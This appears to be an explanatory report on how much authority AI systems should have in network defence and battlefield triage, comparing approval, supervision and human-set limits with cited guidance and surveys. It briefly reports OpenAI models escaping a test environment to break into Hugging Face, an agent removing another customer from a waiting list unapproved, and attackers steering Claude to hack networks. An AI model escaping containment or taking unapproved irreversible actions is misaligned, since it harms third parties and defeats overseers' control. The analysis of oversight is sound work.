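# AI that acts without human approval in cyber defence and single-operator settings: supervision, autonomy and human-set limits

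## When no person can decide in time

Most AI systems that propose consequential actions leave the final decision to a person. This fails when harm occurs before anyone qualified can respond, which can happen when defending computer networks or in work that depends on a sole operator, such as a medic or pilot who is the only person present qualified to decide. Armed forces, researchers and security companies are developing AI systems for both settings, but they disagree about how much these systems may do without a person's approval.

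### A network at night and a patrol without its medic

Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's network on Friday evening with a stolen password. At three the next morning, the intruder starts ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that the intruder can demand money for the key. The analyst on call is asleep. By the time she has read the alert, logged in and worked out what it means, the ransomware has reached several more servers.

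The hour is realistic. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that intruders launched 88% of the ransomware in its own casework outside business hours. That casework comprises 661 cases from organisations in 70 countries, which Sophos handled between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026). A forty-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it, so random timing would produce a figure not far below 88%. The equivalent figure for data theft, 79%, is hardly above chance. But whether intruders choose these hours deliberately makes little difference to the defender, because most attacks of this kind are still launched when few people are at their desks.

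The people who would normally deal with the attack work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks and responds to intrusions. Sensors on computers, mail servers and login systems send the team alerts. An analyst first decides which alerts deserve attention, since some are false positives, harmless activity that the software took for an attack. She then investigates, and if the attack is real she contains it, which means stopping the spread and leaving repairs for later. The common containment actions are simple enough:

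- cutting an infected computer off from the network
- suspending a user's account, or forcing it to log out everywhere
- blocking traffic to a suspicious address at the firewall, the filter between one network and another
- stopping a running program or locking away a file.

An analyst can usually undo these actions quickly, but each one disrupts work while it lasts. Stolen passwords, guessed passwords and similar abuses of identity accounted for 67% of root causes in the Sophos cases. An intruder who gets in this way looks like an employee, and the account the analyst suspends may well belong to an employee who needs it on Monday or, in a hospital, immediately.

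In the second case, a patrol of a dozen soldiers is under fire. Five are wounded, including the medic, who is unconscious. The others have tourniquets and basic first-aid training, and no helicopter can reach the patrol. Somebody has to triage, which means choosing whom to treat first when there is not enough help for everyone.

Triage is only partly a medical judgement. *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research from DARPA, the US military's research agency, defines it as sorting and prioritising casualties according to the tactical situation, the mission and the available resources. These considerations can conflict. In *Shifting the Paradigm* (2025), Austin, a US Army major, gives the example that one casualty with severe bleeding can need so much donated blood that giving it would put an entire platoon out of action. Austin also describes the gravest triage label, "expectant",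 for a casualty whom the medic expects to die. A poorly trained soldier may apply it to someone who could have lived, and that mistake cannot be reversed the next morning in the way that an analyst can restore a suspended account.

Austin draws on the war in Ukraine, where front-line troops go without medical care for days and evacuation vehicles never come because they are such easy targets. He expects mass-casualty events in a large war to overwhelm even uninjured medics. A conscious medic may also be unable to direct the response. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) warns that medical personnel who begin treating casualties tend to lose track of the wider situation, so the unit has to be able to carry out its casualty plan without their direction.

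### Three reasons for a missing decision

All these cases lack a human, but they present at least three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Some events happen too fast for a person to decide how to respond. The clearest example, automatic air defence, predates modern AI. These systems identify and respond to incoming missiles faster than a human operator could, and militaries have used them for more than twenty years, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for the UK Parliament. More staff would not help a ship under missile attack, because in practice only a machine can respond fast enough. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence expects the problem to spread as new technologies compress decision times and "often require responses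 at machine speed".

The ransomware case fits this description less well than it first appears to. In the Sophos cases, the median intruder took 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft service that controls who may log in to what, which is long enough for an analyst on a night shift to notice and act. Part of the problem is therefore staffing, which money can fix. More staff would not help with any stage of an attack that finishes before an attentive, competent analyst could investigate it, and AI may be adding to those stages. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) cite an attack that the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025. The attackers used its model Claude to direct ordinary hacking tools almost independently against several networks at once. They argue that defenders must now react to attacks that progress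 as fast as a language model produces text. Sophos did not see AI-driven campaigns of this kind displacing established methods in its cases up to October 2025, so the argument is more about where attacks are heading than about what most victims had faced by then.

The patrol has a different problem. Its soldiers may have several minutes, and seven unhurt people are present, but they lack the medic's judgement. A faster computer would not help unless it could also supply that judgement. The patrol needs someone or something competent to take the medic's place.

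Other soldiers can also stand in for a medic, and Austin's own answer is to train all of them. The US Army requires combat lifesaver training, a course in advanced first aid, for only one soldier per squad or crew, whereas the 75th Ranger Regiment trains every Ranger to a comparable standard. Between 2001 and 2010, the regiment's rate of potentially survivable deaths was 3%, against a Defense Department average of 24%. Rangers differ from other soldiers in much more than first aid, so training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an AI that stands in for a medic should have to do better than well-trained comrades would have done, not just better than no help at all.

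Finally, the right person may be awake, competent and have enough time to decide, but be unable to get a message through. Radio links have limited capacity, and adversaries may try to block them. Engineers can reduce dependence on these links by putting more computing on board the vehicle, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology observes that the system then has to behave as expected without monitoring. In this case, the remedy is for the person to tell the system in advance what it should try to achieve and what it must avoid.

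*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a fictional example of such an instruction, in which a robotic ground vehicle evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander sets the priorities, the main control measures and the intended result, getting the soldier to surgery. The vehicle then makes the local decisions, such as what to do about a route that debris often blocks. Officers already command human subordinates this way, by stating the purpose and leaving the method open. However, a human lieutenant understands much that a short order leaves unstated, and it is not obvious how much of that understanding a vehicle would have.

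Real emergencies mix the three. A patrol may lose its medic and its radio at the same time. The other two remedies also involve prior instruction, since somebody has to authorise the machine in advance to respond at machine speed or in a medic's place.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and officers usually describe the human role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system observes, selects an action and carries it out. People use phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, but asking what happens if nobody responds makes their meaning clear enough.

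With a **human in the loop**, the software proposes cutting off an infected server, but the server stays connected until a person approves. With a **human on the loop**, the action goes ahead by default while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With a **human off the loop**, the action also goes ahead, but no person is approving or watching at that moment. The system is restrained by its limits, the rules that people set earlier about which actions it may take, on what, when and for how long.

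The question clearly separates "in the loop" from "on the loop". It separates "on the loop" from "off the loop" less clearly, because in both cases the system acts if nobody objects. The difference is whether somebody was able to object, which depends on the person and her circumstances and can't be determined by inspecting the software. If the supervisor falls asleep at her console, a system that company policy describes as "on the loop" is "off the loop" while she sleeps.

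Other writers define these terms differently. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) counts a human as in the loop at any point where a person could exercise a veto, even if the review comes later. This broad usage suits his purpose, which is to criticise companies that advertise "fully autonomous" hacking tools while their own staff check the results. But it does not distinguish a system that waits for an answer from one that does not, and the sleeping analyst's employer needs that distinction. The magazine Proto (2022) overstates the system's independence when it defines "human off the loop" as completely autonomous. A system with nobody watching may still be under very tight limits, and it may not be autonomous at all in the engineering sense.

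These labels apply to one action at one time, so a single product can carry all three. The same defensive software might quarantine a suspicious attachment with nobody watching, isolate a laptop while an analyst looks on, and wait for a signature before disconnecting the payroll system, where a mistake could do more harm. Circumstances can also change the mode. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, describes the Phalanx gun that protects British naval ships from missiles. The crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and it then finds, tracks and fires on incoming missiles with nobody directly supervising.

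The US Army is considering something similar for its networks. After a 2026 wargame with technology executives, officials began to discuss a "risk continuum", a policy on when AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves) might act with less supervision, Breaking Defense reported. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that a country under a barrage of cyberattacks in wartime might accept risks that it would refuse in peacetime. For now, the Army's agents work under human supervision and commanders decide which risks they may handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that the head of the command said it constantly refines its oversight of AI.

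### Automation and autonomy

Apart from how far a person is involved, systems differ in how they arrive at an action, and the usual distinction is between automation and autonomy.

Automation follows fixed if-then responses. MCDC's *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, a multinational military guidance document, says it requires fixed inputs, rules and defined outputs. For example, a security team might write a rule that disconnects a computer from the network if any program on it rewrites more than 500 files in a minute. The team can work out beforehand that the rule will fire every time a program passes that limit, whether the program is ransomware or a poorly designed backup job.

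An autonomous system chooses among responses. It might react to the same burst of rewritten files by checking whether a backup was due and who had logged in, then deciding whether to suspend the account, isolate the computer or do neither. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory defines autonomy as a system's use of AI to determine its own course of action, although the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that there is no agreed definition. Such a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed in advance, but this also means that nobody can list its responses in advance. Dotterrer and colleagues report that defensive agents trained by trial and error in simulated networks are good at quick tactical choices, such as picking a containment action or adjusting a firewall rule, but struggle with unfamiliar network layouts and with anything that depends on context.

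A system's level of autonomy varies separately from the level of human involvement. British military doctrine classed Phalanx as merely "automated", yet it can fire without immediate supervision. A very sophisticated AI agent, by contrast, may only draft recommendations for an analyst to approve.

The Ministry of Defence's strategy grades systems on a five-level spectrum that runs from manual operation through automation to autonomy:

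1. **Human operated.** A person does the work.
2. **Operator assistance.** The system helps the person.
3. **Task autonomy.** The operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
4. **Conditional autonomy.** The operator selects an action, and the system carries it out under supervision in specified conditions. (Designers of self-driving cars have a term for such declared conditions, the operational design domain.)
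5. **Highly autonomous.** The system makes independent decisions within goals that people define.

The spectrum is useful as a rough grading, but it combines two questions in one scale, who selects the action and whether a person supervises it. Consider software that selects its own containment action while an analyst stands ready to reverse it. The software is beyond level four, where the operator selects the action, but it has a supervisor, which the description of level five does not mention. The ministry adds that the right degree of oversight depends on the system's design, the mission and the context, which implies that the level alone does not determine it.

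Mayoral-Vilches offers a rival scale for security tools, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. It runs from level zero to level five and grades a tool by how many of four jobs it can do by itself: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them and mitigating them. In 2025 he placed the best tools at levels three and four and thought that no system had reached level five, where the AI handles every task in all conditions. He works for a company that builds one of those tools, and his placements may now be out of date. His worry about labels is less dated. An organisation that buys a tool sold as autonomous, when it only follows fixed rules, may withdraw its supervisors just when an attacker is looking for a situation the rules do not cover.

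DARPA's In the Moment programme began with battlefield triage and moved into cybersecurity in its second phase, from April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. Researchers in at least one programme therefore already treat delegation in the two settings as a common problem. Opinion divides three ways on what the AI should be free to do in these settings. Some think it should propose an action and wait for a person's approval, even when the delay does harm. Others would let it act at once, as long as a supervisor is watching and can stop it. A third group would let it act with nobody watching, within limits that people set beforehand.

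## The case for requiring a person's approval

People who want the AI to wait for approval know that waiting can do harm. But they argue that the AI has too little information about the situation to act well alone, and that its mistakes harm the network or casualty it was supposed to protect.

A person asked to approve an action may have, or be able to get, information that the software lacks. Suppose a hospital's defensive software sees one account open nine hundred patient records in ten minutes, at two on a Saturday morning. This could be theft, or it could be a clerk moving a ward's files to a new system at a time managers chose because it was quiet, and the logs would look much the same. An analyst can ring the ward and ask, and she may know that suspending the account would leave the night staff without drug charts. The hospital could give the software the schedule for the move, but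 only if somebody thought of it beforehand, and organisations depend on many arrangements that nobody writes down. Similarly, a sensor on a wounded man may report no pulse when a soldier kneeling beside him can see that the strap has slipped.

An agent can also misjudge what people want even when it understands the facts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. If the agent had asked for approval first, the user could have refused.

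### When the defence causes the outage

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political.

An attacker can tell when an attempt has worked because the malware reports back. Automated tools do well with such a clear signal, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no comparable signal, and they act on systems that people are using. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's examples of defensive actions that cause damage: a patch that takes down the VPN, which staff use to reach the network from outside, or a firewall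 rule that breaks part of the business. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that took down the company's IT and a botched defence that did the same, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

The "political" part covers much of a defender's ordinary work. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists the NCSC's examples, such as finding the budget to replace an old server or getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it might break. An AI system can't decide who should pay for the server or who should accept the risk of the firewall change.

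Chismon's point about the missing signal is more convincing for patches and firewall rules than for an overnight ransomware attack. If the software isolates a server and the encryption stops spreading, that is a fairly good sign that the action worked. But the software may have no way to check whether the company can do without that server. His point about disruption therefore applies to emergency containment, while his point about the missing signal applies only in part.

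Chismon does not present approval as a permanent rule. He suggests judging the risk of automating a task by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk work such as summarising reports about attackers for human analysts. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the NCSC's interim guidance from August 2026 similarly has organisations decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose technical controls. The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive agents. Computer Weekly reports that the centre envisages agents finding weaknesses and defending against them without necessarily needing human intervention. Chismon objects that nobody yet knows how to make such actions safe enough, but future research could resolve this.

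### Someone to answer for it

Requiring approval also makes it clear who is responsible for an action. If an analyst approves disconnecting the payroll server and employees go unpaid, the company knows who made the decision and can ask her why. If software disconnects the server without approval, the company may have to decide whether to hold responsible the vendor, the engineer who configured the product or the manager who bought it.

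This argument is weaker than the one about context, because an organisation can assign responsibility without requiring a person to approve each action. In an article reprinted by New Business, the NCSC holds people accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences, whether or not anyone approved a particular action. It wants organisations to settle who owns an agent and who can stop it before they connect the agent to real systems. Requiring approval means that a person also reviews the particular action before it happens. That review is worth a lot if the person considers the action carefully, and much less if they are clicking through a long run of alerts.

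### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It covers agents built on large language models in any organisation, including those used for cyber defence.

They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation should start small, give an agent more independence as it learns how the agent behaves, and reduce that independence after failures.

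The agencies emphasise least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its task requires. They describe an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of what passed through the firewall. An agent with permission only to install patches could not have deleted the logs, however persuasive the request. The agencies recommend giving agents credentials for powerful actions only when they need them.

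Their advice on human approval is fairly specific:

- The people who design or operate the system decide when it needs approval. The agent does not.
- The agent takes no high-impact action without prior approval.
- A person reviews actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- When the situation is uncertain, the agent stops and refers it to a person.
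- The organisation clearly assigns responsibility for errors and bad outcomes.

An agent that chose when to ask for approval could avoid asking by classing its own action as minor.

Much then depends on what counts as high-impact. The agencies want organisations to classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leaves each organisation to decide which actions qualify. Disconnecting the server that controls every login would presumably count as high-impact, but isolating a receptionist's laptop would not.

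The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) deals directly with defensive software, but it is harder to apply. The directorate recommends a human in the loop for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, this covers all containment, since even logging a user out changes the state of a system. But the directorate also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks (prepared sequences of steps) at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. The two passages are consistent only if "state-changing" is meant more narrowly. The directorate probably means that routine steps can go ahead without approval, that AI should propose containment for human review in uncertain cases, and that destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data, should wait for approval.

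The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its call for human approval of high-impact actions in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary deployed agent would do this. But it helps explain why the agencies prefer not to let an agent judge the limits of its own authority.

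### Attacking agents run freely, defending agents mostly wait

Researchers who build security agents already treat attack and defence differently. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and graded the systems in them by how much authority their designers intended them to have. It compared 47 offensive systems, which look for ways to break into networks and software, with 35 defensive ones, leaving out systems that do both.

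| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend actions only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Carry out the whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

Shahriar and colleagues count every system below level three as requiring a person's approval. By that measure, 17% of the offensive systems and 86% of the defensive ones require it.

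The gap is large, but the researchers inferred the approval gate from each system's level, so the 86% includes five systems that only make recommendations and take no action for anyone to approve. Only the ten systems at level two clearly work the way supporters of approval have in mind, acting by themselves up to a critical point and then waiting. The survey also counts systems in research papers, which may differ from the products that companies run. Shahriar and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who studied working security operations centres and found that language models mostly served as assistants to analysts.

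According to the survey, the gap exists because designers deliberately restrict defensive agents out of concern for safety, accountability and operational risk. A count of systems can't establish the designers' motives, but other details in the survey are consistent with this explanation. Offensive agents often work in sandboxes, closed test environments where a failed attack doesn't damage anything people need. Only six papers dealt with responding to incidents, compared with 27 on detecting them, and the researchers attribute the rarity of fully autonomous response to the consequences of quarantining computers or cutting connections. Even the fully autonomous defensive system they give as an example works on threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), which is far less disruptive than disconnecting a hospital server.

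### A physician at the other end of the radio

Ambulance crews in many places give some treatments under standing orders that a physician has signed in advance, and call a physician for permission before giving others. A patrol whose medic is unconscious could work similarly. The AI would use sensor readings and the soldiers' descriptions to propose whom to treat first. A physician at a distant hospital would approve or change the plan, and the unhurt soldiers would carry it out.

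This suits the patrol better than a network under a very fast attack, because a physician can supply the missing medical judgement remotely. But it needs a radio link that lasts until the decision is made. A voice channel might be enough for a yes or no, but a physician judging a wound would want pictures and vital signs, which need more bandwidth. Transmitting can also reveal the patrol's position.

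It also needs an available physician. Austin expects mass-casualty events in a large war, during which several patrols might call at once and the physicians would have to triage the calls. The patrol must also include someone who can carry out what the physician approves, such as a surgical procedure.

The physician must also be able to check the proposal, which is harder to arrange because she cannot examine the casualties herself. If the AI also selects and summarises the information she receives, she is relying on its account of the patients to judge its plan, and a slipped sensor could mislead them both. She would need some independent source of information, even if it is only a soldier answering her questions.

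The physician also lacks some of the relevant knowledge. The patrol leader is more likely to know what supplies are left and whether everyone must move in ten minutes. It may be sensible to require two approvals, with the physician deciding the medical priorities and the leader deciding how much time, blood and manpower the patrol can use. This would draw on more of the relevant knowledge, but it would take longer.

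Approval is most valuable here for irreversible decisions, such as labelling a casualty "expectant" (unlikely to survive). A soldier trained to use a tourniquet should not have to wait for permission to tighten one.

### When nobody answers

The strongest objection to requiring approval is that when nobody answers, the system does nothing while the ransomware keeps spreading or the casualty keeps bleeding. The person may also be away when she is most needed, as the night and weekend attacks in the Sophos cases suggest.

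The usual reply is that such cases are rare, and that the system can handle them with reversible actions. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, wants a human in the loop by default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems or data. He accepts that automated containment can help in the first seconds of an attack, provided that the system hands over to people when its confidence drops or the stakes are too high. This is a substantial concession, because if software may isolate a laptop when nobody responds, someone must decide in advance which laptops it may isolate and for how long.

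How often nobody is available to give approval depends on the organisation. A bank with a night shift may rarely have this problem, while a small company whose only analyst is asleep has it every night. Supporters of approval can fairly answer that the company should pay for better cover. They can also point to delays that occur even when someone is awake. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, attributes much of the lost time to other parts of the organisation deliberating after the alert, in a process that can take days. A company with such delays might gain more by letting its on-call analyst act immediately than by replacing her with software.

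That is an argument for giving one person authority, though, and against long chains of approval. MalwareTech also observes that organisations often leave stolen passwords active because changing them might disrupt the people or services using them. In these cases the intruder gains time because people act on their knowledge of the business, which is supposed to make human approval valuable.

Letting an AI act unattended only when people can reverse its actions works reasonably well on most office networks. It works less well in a hospital, where staff can restore a suspended account but can't recover the hours they lost without it. It hardly works for triage, because the time and blood used to treat one casualty first are no longer available for another. If the radio fails, the patrol's sergeant can still approve the AI's plan and take responsibility for it. He may know the tactical situation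 better than anyone, but he can't tell whether the medical advice is right.

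## The case for supervision with a power to stop

A system that needs approval does nothing when nobody answers, so supporters of human-on-the-loop operation would let it act first and have a supervisor correct it.

Suppose a hospital account opens nine hundred patient records at two in the morning. If the software needs approval to act, the account stays open while the analyst rings the ward, and a thief could keep copying records until she has finished. Under supervision, the software suspends the account immediately and she makes the same call. If the user is a clerk moving files, she restores the account and he has lost ten minutes. She uses the same knowledge of the hospital in both cases, but the risk to the hospital while she checks is different. For most accounts, ten minutes of interruption does much less harm than ten minutes of theft. The interruption may do more harm if the night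 staff need that account to read drug charts.

Supervision also lets one person oversee many more actions. Suppose the software proposes 200 containment actions in an eight-hour shift, and each takes five minutes to check. Approving them all would take nearly seventeen hours. A supervisor who checks only the twenty most disruptive needs less than two, and the other 180 go ahead without her. *PocketAgents* (2026), which presents a library of defensive agents, describes a similar bottleneck in real security operations centres, where attackers can move faster than analysts can sort alerts by hand. The load may well grow, since companies will soon deploy AI agents by the thousands, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). Choosing the right twenty matters a great deal, because nobody examines the other 180 unless something visibly goes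 wrong.

### A warning from 2016

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, made an early official version of this argument in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). Discussing the Internet of Things (thermostats, televisions, vehicles and other everyday devices that connect to the internet), the Board wrote that the scale and speed of attacks would overwhelm defences with a human in the loop. It cited an estimate that there would be more than 50 billion such devices by 2020 and noted that most had little built-in security.

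The Board argued that sophisticated attacks on ordinary networks happen much faster than people can decide how to respond. It pointed to Tutelage, a system that inspected more than three million packets (small units of network traffic) per second on the Pentagon's main unclassified network. By the Board's account, Tutelage had prevented hundreds of millions of attacks in five years. No team of analysts could approve responses at that rate. But these figures don't show how much harmless traffic Tutelage blocked or how often anyone overruled it, so they are better evidence for letting machines respond at their own speed than for supervising them.

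The Board wanted US Cyber Command to build on Tutelage with software that would devise possible responses to an attack and check them against law, policy and the rules of engagement. The software could carry out a response that passed. If every response broke a rule, it would show which rule and look for a workaround or request a waiver, though the Board conceded that this might be too late to stop an imminent attack. In this design, people mostly set rules beforehand and grant exceptions. The Board's diagram of a human on the loop similarly shows the supervisor allowing actions outside the system's designed constraints, rather than standing by to stop the system.

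Two years later, the Software Engineering Institute's *Man-on-the-Loop Architecture Research and Prototyping* (2018) repeated the Board's warning but applied it to cyber-attacks in general. The institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had built a human-on-the-loop prototype for the Pentagon, though it analysed intelligence and surveillance data rather than defending a network. It suggested courses of action for a given level of risk, and the institute also prototyped a real-time check that the software was working correctly. The Pentagon's research office wanted enough confidence in the system that staff would not "feel impelled to jump back into the loop". That goal makes sense if people keep interrupting software that works. But a supervisor who never feels that impulse is a poor safeguard, so her confidence needs to fall when the real-time checks find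 a fault.

Nextgov's *The Most Militarily Decisive Use of Autonomy You Won’t See* (2016) attributed much of the distrust of autonomous cyber defence to training and wargames that did not provide for a human on the loop.

NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre in Germany, later published a more hesitant essay, *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), which leaves its title question open. Cowen and Williams work for a contractor and write about hypersonic weapons, which leave defenders very little time. They treat human-on-the-loop operation as a possible precautionary stage between approval and full autonomy, and they consider a human in the loop mandatory during testing, training and early use. Even later, they generally prefer "management by consent", in which the operator agrees to each action, to "management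 by exception", in which she reacts when something looks wrong. Having to agree keeps the operator engaged, whereas someone who watches a reliable machine for hours tends to stop questioning it. They drop this preference only when there is almost no time to respond.

Neither the institute nor the essay tested supervised cyber defence, so their support for it is indirect, but official opinion has moved towards supervision. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

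### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor has to see a mistake to correct it. The Defense Science Board wanted autonomous systems to show people their current state and give enough warning for people to predict what the systems would do next. A console that displays "account suspended" barely shows the current state. The analyst also needs to know that the account belongs to a doctor on night duty, what evidence the software acted on, and which accounts it is about to suspend.

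Cowen and Williams describe a display for ship-defence teams that showed completed, current and upcoming tasks as icons, so that operators spent less time searching through raw data. They also want displays to show when a system is having difficulty. An unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller might hold its position by running its engine harder, and everything would look normal until the engine reached its limit. The operator should be able to see that the boat is compensating and how quickly the problem is growing. Security software could mask a growing problem in the same way. If it isolates four computers in one hour and forty in the next, every isolation may have succeeded even though the attack is spreading faster than the software can contain it.

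The supervisor also needs a stop control that works. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. But shutting the agent down during an attack also removes the defence it provides. To correct an ordinary mistake, an analyst needs a narrower control, such as an order to leave one server alone while the agent keeps working elsewhere.

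An analyst who is able to stop the AI also needs the authority and incentive to do so. The NCSC text that New Business reprinted says the people responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". If an analyst's managers would blame her for letting ransomware through but not for a needless outage, she has little reason to stop the AI.

A reliable undo gives the supervisor more time to catch a mistake. If she can restore a suspended account, she only has to do so before the disruption causes lasting harm. She might have half an hour if the account belongs to an office worker, but perhaps a minute if it belongs to a doctor on duty. The Five Eyes guidance, as quoted by ASIS International, tells organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, would authorise autonomous cyber defence only when people can limit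 its actions in advance, interrupt them, recover from them and reconstruct them afterwards.

Triage decisions cannot be undone in this way. Under supervision, the soldiers on the patrol would follow the AI's treatment order unless the sergeant overruled it. This would save him the time of approving each step, but he has no medic's training and would have to catch any mistake before the soldiers acted on it.

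Supporters of supervision usually want high-impact actions, such as disconnecting the login server, to wait for approval. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that White House policy forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For most organisations, it is less obvious which actions should need approval. If the software escalates too many, it recreates the approval queue, and if it escalates too few, the supervisor learns about serious actions only after they have happened.

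### The National Defense University model

Supervision also changes the point at which people exercise their judgement. In *Losing the Loop*, two essays for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this change using a model with five levels of autonomy. Both work at the university, but the views are their own.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Main risk |
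|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the data |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides, relying partly on the system | The system narrows the options before she sees them |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Watches and can intervene | She monitors passively and comes to accept what the machine does |
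| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads across many people |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Nobody can clearly attribute actions, conflicts escalate and command becomes unclear |

Human-on-the-loop operation is closest to level three. Above that level, people exercise their judgement mainly by designing the system, authorising its use and writing the policies that constrain it. Annett and Giordano argue that human judgement remains as autonomy rises, but that people lose the chance to deliberate at the point of action. They also value slower procedures, which used to force people to pause, reflect and take responsibility.

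People also lose independent knowledge of the results. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may judge an operation using data from the system that helped to direct it, which creates an illusion of precision and control. Defensive software could cause the same problem. It might isolate a server and report that the attack had stopped, while the intruder carried on from a computer the software's sensors didn't cover.

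Making judgements in advance has greater advantages than the model suggests. A security team writing policy has time to consult the hospital's managers and argue about difficult cases, which an analyst woken at three in the morning does not. But the team can judge kinds of cases well and still get an individual case wrong, such as the clerk's. Friction is also less valuable in cyber defence than the essays suggest, because delays like the days of internal deliberation that MalwareTech described mostly help the intruder.

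Annett and Giordano call the effects on operators' thinking "measurable" but offer no measurements, so their model is more useful as a list of effects to look for than as evidence that they occur. They also read Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI-based systems in operations. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the policy has never required a human in the loop in every case, although officials often make this stronger claim. The two readings are compatible if "involvement" includes authorising a system beforehand, which is the shift that Annett and Giordano describe.

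Under the Synthesized Command and Control proposal, passive monitoring is insufficient at level three, and supervisors must intervene or review what the system has done at set points. The proposal also includes mandatory human approval above defined thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit. It increases human involvement when the risk is high and gives the system more autonomy when time is short. However, it gives no rule for which takes priority when a threat is both high-risk and urgent, such as ransomware about to reach a hospital's login server.

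### Too little control or too much delay

*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that when a reviewer can't meaningfully check a decision, the decision is effectively autonomous, whatever it is called in the policy. Its example is a Microsoft programme that used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, "digital escorts" in the United States entered the engineers' changes for them, often without understanding the code. The escorts could in principle have refused a change, but they didn't know enough to tell when they should.

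Lack of time can weaken a person's supervision of defensive software much as lack of expertise can. This matters less if she can reverse the software's action, because she doesn't then have to respond within a second. It matters most when the action is both fast and irreversible, since a stop button may then do little except leave her to take the blame. Even with enough time, she may not check closely because she has become too used to trusting the software, as Cowen and Williams warn.

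The article's other objection is that a defence runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decisions. Strictly, this is an objection to approval, because a supervised system acts without waiting. But the system still has to wait when it escalates a decision to a person, possibly for the actions where speed matters most. For example, disconnecting the login server may be the only way to stop a very fast attack, but most organisations would reserve that kind of action for a person.

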